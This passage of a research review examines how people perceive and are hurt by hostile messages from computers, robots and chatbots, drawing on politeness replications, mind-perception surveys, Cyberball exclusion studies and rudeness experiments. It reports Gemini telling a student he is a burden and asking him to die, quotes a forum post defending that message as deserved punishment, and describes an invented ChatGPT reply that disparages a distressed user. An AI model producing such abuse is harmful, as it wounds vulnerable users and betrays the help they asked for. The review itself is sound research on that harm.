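The hostile statements, which included sarcasm and remarks such as "You're wrong", are the most relevant here. Shechtman and Horowitz had selected students who rated themselves as clearly assertive or clearly unassertive. Assertive students who received bossy replies supposedly from a person averaged nearly three hostile statements each. Every other group averaged fewer than one, including the assertive students who received the same replies supposedly from a program.

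The students did not respond to an overbearing machine as they did to an overbearing person, which weakens the case for using CASA to explain reactions to hostile output. But bossy advice about a flashlight is much milder than abuse, and Shechtman and Horowitz counted what the students typed, not what they felt. A student might find a program as irritating as a person but see no point in telling it so.

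Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. So the claim that media equal real life is too strong, but people may still give computers some of the social treatment they give each other.

### Attempts to repeat the politeness experiment

Some of the contrary evidence is almost as old as the theory. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) reported that people were not polite to small computers. Tourangeau and colleagues (2003) tested whether adding human touches to a survey, such as pictures and voices, made people give more socially acceptable answers. The additions made very little difference in three experiments, each with more than a thousand people.

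In 2018, Carolus and colleagues repeated the politeness experiment with smartphones and 108 participants. Participants rated a phone no higher when they answered on that phone than when they answered on another phone in the laboratory. They gave lower ratings when they answered on their own phones, perhaps because they felt freer to be honest there. Gambino and colleagues and Heyselaar, whose own replication is described below, both list this study as support for CASA, although the comparison closest to the original experiment did not show the politeness effect.

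In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction Overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) used robots, which ought to trigger more social behaviour than a screen of text. They had 107 students at a military university in Munich chat for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked the students how much they liked Pepper. The average rating on a five-point scale was highest with the tablet (3.09), followed by Pepper (3.05) and the other robot (2.78), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

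That experiment is only modest evidence against politeness. The difference between the two robots is compatible with anything from no effect to a large one, and Leichtmann and Nitsch calculate that they would have needed 222 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of typical size. They also asked whether participants had thought about "the human behind the machine" while giving their ratings, and the average answer was 3.3 out of 5. The question itself may have suggested the idea, but the answers still make the programmer explanation harder to dismiss than it was when Reeves and Nass's participants all denied having thought of a programmer.

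Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original much more closely, using its published scripts and materials. Of her 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, 74 rated the computer that had taught them on that same computer, and 58 rated it on an identical one next door. Both groups' ratings averaged 5.7. With groups of this size, the true politeness effect is unlikely to be larger than about 0.3 standard deviations.

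The theory could still be right despite this result. Heyselaar mentions that people today may assume that all computers share their data through the cloud, in which case her participants might have been polite on both machines. Her figures fit this explanation well. Both averages are close to the original polite group's 5.6 and well above the franker group's 4.5, and the spread of the answers was also closer to the polite group's. But comparing Dutch students in 2022 with Stanford students in the 1990s is risky, since the Dutch students may just have liked the lesson more. The paper questionnaire, which Heyselaar left out, would have helped to settle the matter, because people don't expect the computer to see what they write on paper.

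Heyselaar's own explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is emerging and stop once they are used to it. The Stanford students used computers daily, but mostly to write, and a computer that taught them and praised itself was new to them. As support, she cites social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a robot that asked for help in 2016, and the lack of such responses to more familiar technology.

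Two findings don't fit the novelty account well. Only five of Leichtmann and Nitsch's 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, so Pepper was probably new to most of them, yet they showed no clear politeness. Lombard and Xu also cite a 2004 study in which people with more computer experience responded more warmly to a computer's flattery, the opposite of what the novelty account would predict.

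Another explanation is that the original effect was never as large as it looked. An experiment with ten people per group can produce a big difference by chance, and nobody ran a large version in the 1990s to check. Heyselaar's result shows that the effect is now small or absent for desktop computers, but it cannot show whether the effect faded or was always small.

### Predictions for chatbots

The theories differ on how people will respond to language models as they get used to them. Reeves and Nass held that experience makes no difference, because human brains do not change in a few decades. Gambino and colleagues would expect people to keep responding without much thought, but increasingly with scripts they have developed for interacting with machines. Heyselaar thinks that people still treat chatbots as social actors because chatbots are new, and that this may stop within a single generation.

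*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a recent study of how people talk to language models, accepts the novelty account and expects CASA to apply to chatbots because they are still emerging. It adds that chatbots give off more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could. The cues matter more, because they may remain after the novelty wears off. Lombard and Xu rank written language as a weak cue that can't trigger a social response alone. But they think that responsiveness can, and that informal language and references to oneself strengthen the response. The Stanford computer never said "I" and gave everyone the same lesson, whereas Gemini addressed Reddy as "you" in a conversation that he had shaped with his own questions.

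Language models also make CASA harder to test. A 1990s tutoring program could not react to rudeness, so users had nothing to gain by being polite. A chatbot can react, and ChatGPT tended to match the rudeness of earlier turns in Tantucci and Culpeper's parking disputes. A user who says "please" to a chatbot may be following a mindless script, or may reasonably expect a better answer. The old design avoids this problem because it asks for ratings only after the work is over. It would be worth repeating with two chatbots, where one asks users to rate it and the other asks users to rate the first. The researchers would have to convince people that the two do not share information.

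A more useful experiment on hostile output would vary both the tone of the messages and the supposed identity of the sender. Ludlage (2026), in a student thesis at Leiden University, used this design to study people's emotions. The 104 participants exchanged messages with a polite or impolite partner who appeared to be either a human or a chatbot. With about 26 people in each of the four groups, the study could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was large, around 0.8 standard deviations. It could easily miss an effect if rudeness from a chatbot hurts only somewhat less than rudeness from a person.

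Users may also react differently when a service openly labels its chatbot as AI. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, a study of virtual health advisers, assumes that such a label leaves the social cues in place but may change how people interpret them. This is more cautious than the position of Reeves and Nass, who thought that knowing they were dealing with a machine made little difference to people unless they worked at applying that knowledge.

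### Applying CASA to threats

Very little of the original theory can be assumed to hold in a case like Reddy's. The evidence does not support the claims that everyone responds socially to every machine, or that people respond as strongly to machines as to people. It is still plausible that some people respond socially to some machines they know to be machines, and that they are poor at judging whether they do. A company assessing hostile output therefore cannot assume that a recipient will feel just as they would if a person had sent it, or that someone who knew the source was a chatbot was unaffected.

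The failed replications do not justify that second assumption either, because politeness and fear are different kinds of response. A person who is polite to a computer behaves as though it had feelings to protect, but a computer can hurt or frighten someone who does not treat it that way. Someone could be blunt with a desktop computer and still flinch when a chatbot calls them a burden on society.

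The classic experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to hostile computers, since they concerned politeness, flattery and teamwork. None of the computers described above insulted or threatened anyone, and the closest any came was giving bossy advice. Experiments in which a computer leaves people out of a game are a closer test of whether a computer can hurt people's feelings.

The closest parallel to threats among the classic studies is a 1997 experiment on flattery. Fogg and Nass found that people responded to a computer's praise about as positively when they knew it had nothing to do with their performance as when they thought it was sincere. If people can enjoy praise that nobody meant, they might also be hurt by an insult that nobody meant. But people have a motive to accept compliments and dismiss insults, so they may not respond to both in the same way.

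Reeves and Nass report one incident of apparent hostility. In a software project, a bug made an on-screen character vanish without warning, and users were upset because they thought the character had become angry with them and left. This anecdote about an unnamed product proves little, but Reeves and Nass drew a general lesson from cases like it. They concluded that when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, listeners suspect carelessness, sarcasm or deliberate unpleasantness, even if the speaker is a machine.

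## Why hostile behaviour in particular is read as intended

People seldom wonder what a chatbot meant by a correct answer, and CASA does not explain why an insult should be different, since it predicts social responses to friendly and unfriendly machines alike. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to look for someone behind bad events, which may explain part of the difference. But they have also found many cases in which people saw less motive in a machine than in a person who did the same thing.

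### Planning and feeling

Mind perception is judging how far something can plan and act (agency) and how far it can feel (experience). Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) drew this distinction in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, using an online survey about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents compared the characters in pairs, judging, for example, which was more able to feel pain. From 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers calculated each character's average on 18 mental capacities and looked for capacities whose averages rose and fell together across the characters.

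The capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire and five others, and agency covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents gave Kismet a moderate amount of agency and about as much experience as the dead woman. They gave God a lot of agency but little experience.

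Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. Respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death, and their answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). These correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of them a machine, so they provide little support for predictions about chatbots.

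Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate the agency and experience of 14 AI systems and 12 other things from 0 to 100. The AI systems' average agency scores ran from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. An adult human scored 94. The AI systems' experience scores ran from 5 to 17, and ChatGPT's was about the same as a rock's. But participants judged each system from a picture and two sentences. In another study that Ladak and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT higher on both measures after reading its responses to three prompts.

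On these ratings, a chatbot can plan a little and feel almost nothing. A source that plans without feeling need not lack restraint, though it might look menacing because it could work out how to hurt someone and would feel no fear, embarrassment or pity. Gray and colleagues found that morality and self-control go with agency, and in their survey God had the same combination of planning without feeling.

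Experiments give the idea only partial support. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave 45 people a description of a supercomputer and asked how uneasy it made them, on a five-point scale. A computer that could plan ahead and control itself scored 1.36, hardly more than an ordinary one (1.22), but a computer that could feel hunger and fear scored 3.27. In a further experiment, people were more uneasy about a man who could not feel (2.88) than about a man who could not plan (1.98). Gray and Wegner argue that people expect feelings from humans but not from machines, and are uneasy when those expectations are violated. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, also found that a robot that could feel was the eeriest, but in their experiments a robot that could plan was eerier than one with no mind.

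*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) described a fictional assistant called Corion to participants, then asked how harmful they thought AI was. In all three experiments that varied Corion's autonomy, people who read that it set its own goals and acted independently rated AI as more harmful. The effects were small, and in the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy explained only about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. Reading that Corion had feelings increased perceived harm in one of three experiments.

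Two of the experiments combined descriptions of whether Corion could act alone and whether it could feel, so they come close to testing directly whether a lack of feeling is menacing. Giving Corion feelings made no clear difference to perceived harm. If a lack of feeling were menacing, Corion should have seemed most harmful when it could act alone but not feel. People seem to find a machine that acts on its own slightly threatening, whether or not it can feel.

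Abuse from a chatbot may disturb people for nearly the opposite reason. Gray and Wegner suggest that any machine that seems to feel could be unnerving, including a chatbot that conveys emotions. Rage is one of the capacities that make up experience, and an abusive message looks like rage or contempt. Someone who thought a chatbot felt nothing would then be reading what looked like strong emotion. This is a guess, because none of these experiments included an abusive message.

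### Bad outcomes and unseen agents

Some of the best-known evidence that people see agents behind bad events comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer receives a sum such as $10 and offers part of it to a responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, but neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people usually reject offers of around 20%, giving up money to punish someone who has treated them unfairly.

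In Morewedge's (2009) *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, participants received offers in this game and judged whether a human or a computer had made them. They more often thought it was a human when the offer was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually good.

That could be sound reasoning. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a bad offer came from a person are

P(person | bad) / P(computer | bad) = [P(bad | person) / P(bad | computer)] × [P(person) / P(computer)]

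Suppose a participant thinks that people and computers are equally common partners, but that people make bad offers 30% of the time and computers 15%. The odds are then two to one that a bad offer came from a person. This participant has a low opinion of people but no special tendency to see agents behind bad events.

In Morewedge's next experiment, the human partners had no financial stake in the game, which removed their most obvious reason to make mean offers. Participants still took bad offers as a sign of a human. The strongest evidence for a real bias comes from two more experiments, which used gambles that participants knew they were equally likely to win or lose. They had to judge whether another participant, who was impartial, had influenced the result, and they were most likely to think so when they lost. An impartial person has no more reason to cause a loss than a win, so the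 first ratio in the formula should be 1, and a loss should not change the odds that the person had influenced the result.

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), a much larger online game, produced a similar pattern. More than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger and guessed whether it was a person or a language model.

| Partner | Players who thought it was human, all chats | Players who thought it was human, when it was rude or vulgar |
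|---|---|---|
| Person | 73% | 86.7% |
| Bot | 40% | 47.9% |

Players in this game reasonably took rudeness as a sign that they were talking to a human. Companies train their chatbots to be polite, and many players knew this, so some swore deliberately to prove they were human. The game is therefore better evidence of what people expect of chatbots than of any general bias.

Judges in Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) sometimes cited a lack of cooperation as a reason for thinking that their partner was human. But hostility can also make a person seem like a machine. In a later test by the same researchers, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), one judge chatted with a hostile person and with ELIZA, a 1960s program, and decided with 87% confidence that ELIZA was the human, giving the reason "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

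The bias may start early in life. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed 40 six-month-olds a toy horse struggling to open a box. For half, a mechanical claw helped the horse, and for the rest it pushed the lid shut. The claw then reached repeatedly for one of two toys, and the researchers swapped the toys' positions. Infants who see a human hand in this situation look longer when it reaches for the other toy, as though it had changed its goal. The infants in this study reacted that way only if the claw had shut the box. The researchers had added four infants to each group after a first look at the results, a common practice that makes a false positive more likely.

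These findings apply to Reddy only indirectly, because Morewedge and the guessing games tested whether people thought a person was involved, and Reddy knew he was using Gemini. The infants' response is a closer parallel, because they seemed to attribute a goal to the claw itself.

### Surprise, wording and design

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people attribute human traits to things partly because they need to explain and predict them. Users need an explanation only when a machine does something unexpected, and a motive is an easy one to reach for. Waytz and colleagues tested the role of unpredictability in 2010. Hamlin and Baron note in their review of this research that adults attribute more agency to computers that malfunction more often. Adults also scold a failing computer, though it is hard to imagine them praising one that works.

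But a malfunction is both surprising and bad, so this finding can't show which of the two makes people see intent. To find out, researchers would need to compare a chatbot that pays unexpected compliments with one that insults people so often that they expect it. If surprise matters most, the compliments should seem more intentional than the routine insults.

The wording of a message can also suggest intent. "I" implies a speaker, and "you" implies that the speaker has someone in mind. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) reviews related cues that earlier researchers have linked to seeing a mind in a machine, including emotional dialogue, memory of past conversations and signs that the machine has motives.

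Their own experiment suggests that such cues have limits. They recruited passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Beforehand, half the participants read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotion, and half read that it had neither. Across both groups, the average rating of Jackie's capacity to feel was 2.3 out of 7 after the chat, the same as the participants' earlier rating of AI in general. A friendly conversation did not persuade most people that Jackie could feel. It might still have affected how they behaved during the chat, which these ratings did not measure.

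Human-like design can make angry people angrier. For their paper "Blame the Bot", Cammy Crolic and three colleagues analysed nearly 35,000 customer-service chats and ran experiments with hundreds of people. According to Saïd Business School's summary, *Latest FOMI's study on humanised chatbots*, customers who were already angry reacted worse to a chatbot with human qualities, but customers in a neutral mood did not. The researchers think this happens because a human-like chatbot raises hopes of competent help and then disappoints them. When the chatbot lowered expectations at the start, the angry customers no longer reacted badly.

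This finding has less to do with perceived intent than the paper's title suggests. A customer can be furious with a chatbot for being useless without thinking it meant any harm. The finding also doesn't explain Reddy's reaction, because he wasn't angry when he sat down to do his homework.

### The Gemini message, cue by cue

The message to Reddy contained several of the cues that could make a machine's words seem intentional. It came after a series of ordinary answers, so it needed explaining in a way that they did not. Google called it "non-sensical", which explained little because every sentence made sense.

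The opening words, "This is for you, human", single out a reader and imply that the speaker is not human. Rudeness made the bots in *Human or Not?* seem more like people, but this wording suggests a machine with a will of its own, which readers know from films. "You and only you" then contradicts the most reassuring interpretation, that the same text could have appeared on anyone's screen.

Most of the sentences that follow begin with "you", but the word "I" never appears. If Reddy perceived a speaker, the word "I" wasn't needed, and direct address may have been enough.

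The message also passes judgement on Reddy, for example by calling him a burden on society. Someone who lists another person's faults seems to have thought about that person. "Burden" is common in writing about ageing, so the homework may have made the word more likely, but a reader could easily take it as a pointed reference to the conversation. The message ends by asking him to die, with the word "please". People generally ask for what they want, so the request implies a desire.

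This analysis shows how the message could create an impression of intent, but not which parts of it did. Reddy mentioned only how direct it was. Researchers could learn more by removing one cue at a time, showing each version to different readers, and asking how much the source seemed to mean it.

One user on Google's forum for AI developers even supplied a motive for Gemini's message. In a post titled *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, the user wrote that Gemini had told Reddy "exactly how it feels", and thought that it had acted appropriately. The user assumed that Reddy was cheating in an online test, because some text from a test page seemed to have slipped into the conversation. Another user objected that AI predicts text and does not feel anger.

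The first post may have been a provocation. If it was sincere, its writer saw intent in the message without being its target. Fear cannot explain this, because the writer approved of what Gemini had done. The post treated the abuse as punishment, which would require Gemini to have understood what Reddy was doing and disapproved of it.

### When people see less motive in a machine

People often react differently to a machine's bad behaviour than to a person's, so hostile behaviour doesn't always make them see intent. In some ultimatum games, people have been more willing to accept unfair offers from a computer than from a human. In Shechtman and Horowitz's study, assertive students responded to bossy advice with less hostility when they thought it came from a program rather than a person.

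Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found the same difference in moral outrage. People were less outraged by hiring discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. This counts against the idea that bad behaviour makes people see intent, since discrimination is bad behaviour and people still saw less of a motive behind the algorithm's.

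The two kinds of case may differ in how much people have to infer. When an algorithm rejects women's applications, people have to infer any contempt for women, and anyone who has heard of biased data can explain the rejections another way. An abusive message expresses contempt in words. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the bossy advice was also in words and the students still made allowances for the program.

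Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer asked about guilty intent more directly in 2021. In their story, a person, a corporation or a robot decides to use a fertiliser that may pollute groundwater. According to Ladak and colleagues, participants blamed the robot, but less than they blamed the person or the corporation. Stuart and Kneer also found that people attributed recklessness and a desire to do harm to the robot about as readily as to the other two. But participants blamed the robot less when the pollution happened than when it did not, the opposite of what we would expect if bad outcomes made machines look guiltier.

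In other studies that Ladak and colleagues review, people also blamed machines to some extent. They held AI systems morally responsible for racist parole decisions, and when Monroe and colleagues asked how much blame various offenders deserved, people rated an "advanced robot" near the middle of the scale. In Ladak and colleagues' own survey, the moral agency score combined how wrong it would be for something to harm a person with how far it should be held responsible. A self-driving Tesla scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. Cicero had the highest agency of any AI system but fairly low moral agency. People may therefore judge an AI both by how much damage it could do and by how much of a mind it seems to have.

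Expectations also affect judgements of people and machines differently. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports an experiment with a shared game, in which participants attributed more of the result to a human partner who showed less agency than they had expected. They did not do this with a robot or a computer, perhaps because they had not expected it to make the right choice for the team.

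### First impressions and considered blame

A recipient might immediately feel that a message was deliberate and later conclude that the machine was not to blame. This could reconcile much of the evidence. People would see intent in a hostile message as they read it, but answer more calmly when a researcher asked them to rate ChatGPT's feelings or judge an algorithm.

Hamlin and Baron report that adults tend to see even plainly accidental actions by other people as intentional unless they have the time and motivation to reconsider. Banks and Li report that people similarly use mental states as a shortcut for explaining what a machine does, especially when they have a lot to think about. People's behaviour can also suggest that they see a mind in the machine even when they deny it.

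Timing also matters in the ultimatum game. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* reviews experiments in which responders rejected more unfair offers under time pressure and accepted more after a ten-minute delay. This evidence is weaker, because the delay may have cooled people's anger without changing their view of what the proposer intended.

However, the bias can persist even when people have time to think. Hamlin and Baron also cite research in which people judged whether someone had intentionally caused a side effect. They were more likely to say yes if the side effect was harmful than if it was helpful, even when the description made clear that it was unintended. People typically answer such questions at their own pace.

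A split between immediate and later reactions is plausible for chatbots, but these studies do not establish it because none measured both reactions to the same hostile message. An experiment could show people the same threat from either a chatbot or a person, then ask some immediately and others a day later how intentional the threat was and how much blame its source deserved. If the split is real, people asked immediately should judge the chatbot and the person about equally deliberate, and people asked a day later should see a larger difference.

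Reddy's interviews are consistent with both kinds of reaction. The message frightened him, but when discussing responsibility, he compared Gemini to a faulty device. His sister still called the message malicious after hearing a technical explanation. If the two reactions are separate, the second need not replace the first.

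## How much hostility from a known machine hurts

Reddy's account cannot show whether knowing that Gemini was a program made the experience hurt less. Researchers can test this by treating two groups of people equally badly and telling only one that a machine is responsible. Psychologists have mostly done this with exclusion, which can be hostile without any words, and less often with rudeness, mistakes and unfair offers.

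### Exclusion by a computer

The standard method is Cyberball, a game that the psychologist Kipling Williams and colleagues introduced in 2000. Participants watch figures on a screen throw a ball to each other, and choose who to throw it to when they get it. The researchers tell them that the game is an exercise in visualisation, the other players are people on the internet, and it doesn't matter who gets the ball. A program actually controls the other players. It gives some participants a fair share of the throws. Others get one or two at the start and then no more, in a game that usually lasts 30 to 50 throws.

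Participants then answer questions about four needs that Williams believes exclusion threatens: belonging, self-esteem, control, and meaningful existence (roughly, the sense that one matters). They might rate how much they agree with "I feel poorly accepted" or "I feel non-existent".

The effects are large for such a trivial game. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants in total. Excluded players did worse than included players by an average of 1.36 standard deviations on the first outcome researchers measured, roughly three times the typical effect in social psychology.

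Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to make exclusion so mild that it would stop hurting. In their first study, they convinced some of the 62 participants that they were playing against a computer and the others that they were playing against people. Exclusion by the computer lowered the four needs about as much as exclusion by people.

In their second study, with 77 people, the researchers told some participants that the other players, whether human or computer, were following a script. Participants who believed this had no reason to see malice, because even human players had no choice about where to throw the ball. Exclusion was still "similarly aversive". According to Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), who describe the experiments in *Mobile Health Interventions*, excluded players also felt angry, even when they knew the other players were computers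 or were following a script.

Zadro and colleagues concluded that people are automatically sensitive to the slightest hint of exclusion. Williams argues that this sensitivity evolved because losing the protection of a group could be fatal for early humans, while wrongly sensing exclusion did little harm. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who sensed exclusion too readily. On this account, people feel hurt before they consider who is throwing the ball.

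But the studies were too small to show that exclusion by a computer hurts as much as exclusion by people. If the 62 participants were spread evenly over four groups, each group had about 15 people, and a difference between two groups had to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Hartgerink and colleagues put the effect of exclusion in the standard version of this study, presumably the one with human players, at 1.63 standard deviations. If exclusion by a computer hurt only two-thirds as much, the studies would probably have missed the difference.

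Weschke and Niedeggen (2013), in *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism*, compared players who were more and less convinced that the others were human. They analysed data from 30 people in Berlin. Half played with two supposed co-players sitting in the same room, and half with co-players who were supposedly online. The online group mostly didn't believe this, and after being excluded they rated their agreement that the co-players were computer-generated at an average of 4.1 out of 5, against 2.4 in the same-room group. Yet their mood was no better. On a scale from 4 to 20, bad mood averaged 12.6 in the online group and 11.1 in the same-room group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

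The two groups' brains did respond differently. When an excluded player finally received the ball, an electrical brain response 130 to 210 milliseconds later was weaker in people who had seen their co-players. Questionnaires may therefore miss some of the difference between human and machine sources. Exclusion also made both groups more inclined to think that their co-players were computer-generated, contrary to Morewedge's finding that people attribute bad offers to humans. This complicates the comparison, because some players may have made themselves feel better by deciding that the others were programs.

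People can also react to exclusion that nobody chose. In 2003, Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues told participants that their computers were not yet connected to a game of Cyberball, then scanned their brains while they watched others play. A region that is active during physical pain became more active, though less so than when the other players seemed to exclude them deliberately. The same region also responds to unexpected events, so its activity doesn't prove that the participants felt hurt.

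### Exclusion by robots

In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) turned Cyberball into a physical game. They seated 36 young adults, one at a time, at a table with two robots. One resembled a desk lamp and the other was a ball rolling on a dome. A mechanical arm hidden under the table moved a plastic ball with a magnet while the robots turned to follow it, so the robots seemed to be throwing it. Each game had 39 throws and lasted about five minutes. A third of the participants received the ball 4 times, a third 13 times and a third 29 times.

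People who received it only 4 times reported less belonging, control and meaningful existence than those who received it 13 times, and were in a worse mood. The researchers also used a word-recognition test, which did not rely on people describing their feelings. People usually take slightly longer to recognise negative words, such as "invisible", than neutral ones, unless the words fit what they have just been through. Only the excluded group recognised the negative words without this delay.

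In interviews, 11 of the 12 excluded participants described feeling excluded. One said "I was meaningless", and another wondered whether they had done something wrong. Most attributed the experience to the robots' actions and intentions. Seven of the 12 said it was odd to have feelings about a machine. One had tried to convince herself that they were only robots, but noticed that she "was feeling things".

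No participants played the game with human players, so the experiment cannot show whether the robots hurt less than people would have. It is also unclear how much of the effect was hurt feelings. The number of throws explained about 80% of the variation in participants' sense of control, but only about half of the variation in their sense of belonging. Someone who wants to play but rarely gets the ball has little control over the game, whether or not they feel rejected. Exclusion did not clearly lower self-esteem, though it probably would have if participants had taken the robots' behaviour as a judgement of them.

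A robot that puts its rejection into words may do more damage to self-esteem. Erel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot played Connect 4 with people and told some of them that it did not want to play with them again. Those people had lower self-esteem afterwards than people the robot had not rejected. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023), a paper on robots in groups, mentions a subtler case in which people felt excluded because robots talked to each other in a "robot language".

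### Insults and criticism

Aaron Roth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2019) tested whether a robot's insults affect people's performance. Forty participants each played a strategy game 35 times with the robot Pepper, which praised some of them and disparaged others. Both groups improved with practice, but the disparaged players did less well. The study compared insults with praise, so the gap could mean that praise helped, that insults hurt, or both. One participant disliked Pepper's remarks but did not blame the robot, since someone had programmed it to make them.

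Milder criticism from chatbots divides people. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots give feedback, included a chatbot that challenged its users. Some called its tone "snarky", "crass" or "rude", and one participant said they would probably be too upset to eat after reading its response. Another could not take it seriously and compared it to a comedy routine. Others complained that it was not doing what they had asked.

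Ludlage's thesis is a more direct test. It compared how people reacted to rudeness when they thought they were talking to a chatbot and when they thought they were talking to a person. Everyone chatted for about four minutes with the same language model, GPT-5-mini, but its messages appeared at human typing speed for participants who thought it was a person. In the rude conditions, the model dismissed or challenged some of what participants said. All participants then rated their emotions from 1 to 5.

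| Emotion | Polite, then rude "chatbot" | Increase | Polite, then rude "human" | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six negative emotions | 1.75, 2.65 | 0.90 | 1.79, 3.20 | 1.41 |
| Anger | 1.49, 2.64 | 1.15 | 1.58, 3.65 | 2.07 |
| Irritability | 2.14, 3.44 | 1.30 | 2.08, 4.15 | 2.07 |
| Feeling upset | 1.66, 3.00 | 1.34 | 1.54, 3.40 | 1.86 |
| Nervousness | 1.63, 2.20 | 0.57 | 1.71, 2.70 | 0.99 |

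Rudeness clearly made people feel worse, by about one standard deviation even when they thought they were talking to a chatbot. Believing that the sender was a chatbot may still have reduced the effect substantially. Rudeness from the "chatbot" raised negative emotions by only about two-thirds as much as rudeness from the "human". The difference between the two rude groups was 0.55 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about one point. Ludlage found that the sender's supposed identity had no statistically significant effect on negative emotions overall and concludes that it did not matter, but the study is too small to support that conclusion.

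The label had a statistically significant effect on only one negative emotion, anger. That result could be due to chance, since the thesis tested twelve emotions separately, though irritability, upset and nervousness all differed in the same direction. Some participants in the "human" groups also suspected they were talking to an AI, which would have made the groups more alike.

Participants' comments, which ChatGPT summarised for the thesis, suggest one reason for the difference. People who chatted with a rude "human" often felt attacked, and a few said the chat had raised their adrenaline. Several people who chatted with a rude "chatbot" found it funny or sassy, although others felt annoyed or even sad. Labelling the sender as a chatbot may therefore help some recipients laugh at the hostility without making it hurt others any less.

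### Mistakes and unfair offers

Reactions to people and machines differ more outside the studies of exclusion. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025) ran an experiment with 250 people to compare emotional reactions to errors made by a human or an AI. Human errors produced stronger negative emotions for both minor and serious errors.

The difference depended partly on how much people thought AI could feel. Those who thought AI could feel less than humans reacted more strongly to the human's errors, but this gap was smaller among people who thought AI could feel more. Perceived agency, the capacity to plan, made no significant difference. If the same holds for hostile output, a chatbot that seems to have feelings should hurt more than one that seems only to plan.

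The study was large enough to detect a fairly small difference between the human and the AI, unlike the first Cyberball comparison. But it examined reactions to errors rather than attacks. People may be angrier about a human's mistake than an AI's because they assume the human could have taken more care, and that reason would not apply to deliberate insults.

Unfair offers are closer to deliberate mistreatment. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people playing the ultimatum game for $10. Each received ten offers that supposedly came from people they had met and ten from a computer. Participants rejected unfair offers from people more often than identical offers from the computer. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with pain and disgust.

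The rejections alone are weak evidence that the computer's offers hurt less. Rejecting a person's offer costs that person money, but a computer loses nothing, so someone equally annoyed by both offers would still have more reason to reject the person's. The scans make it less likely that this is the full explanation, because they showed a difference in how people responded to the offers themselves. Weschke and Niedeggen also cite research on exchange games in which people's emotional state changed when they played with humans but not with computers.

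Grekin and colleagues conclude in their review that people's social reactions to computers are consistently detectable but smaller than their reactions to other people. This fits the evidence on mistakes and unfair offers, and probably on rudeness. Exclusion is the main exception, but the studies of it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

### Why a cruel reply counts as bad behaviour

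People can object to a machine's cruelty without feeling wounded by it. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them invented ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user asks for a confidence boost after a rough day. The AI starts with tough love, then suggests that the user may be a flop, that people may find them exhausting and that it may not be worth trying any more.

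Sixteen of the 28 judged this to be bad behaviour. Twelve people said it hurt the user, for example by criticising someone who already felt low. Ten complained that the AI had failed to do its job, because the user had asked for encouragement and received criticism. Nine objected to it acting human, for example by giving advice about bad days without knowing what one feels like. Many gave more than one of these reasons. Banks notes that complaints about the AI failing to do its job or acting human together outnumbered those about hurting the user.

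The participants judged an AI more harshly when it was merely useless. In another conversation, a user wants help structuring a paper, and the AI recommends chaos and contradiction and calls logical consistency "a prison". Twenty-five of the 28 called that bad behaviour. Some people evidently judge a chatbot mainly as a tool and see insults as one kind of fault in it.

Banks's participants read about a fictional person, so their answers show what people disapprove of, not how much the hostility hurts its target. In several interviews, participants even blamed the user for not walking away. Walking away is harder than it looks to an outsider when the user has just read that they are exhausting to be around.

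### Feelings, blame and time

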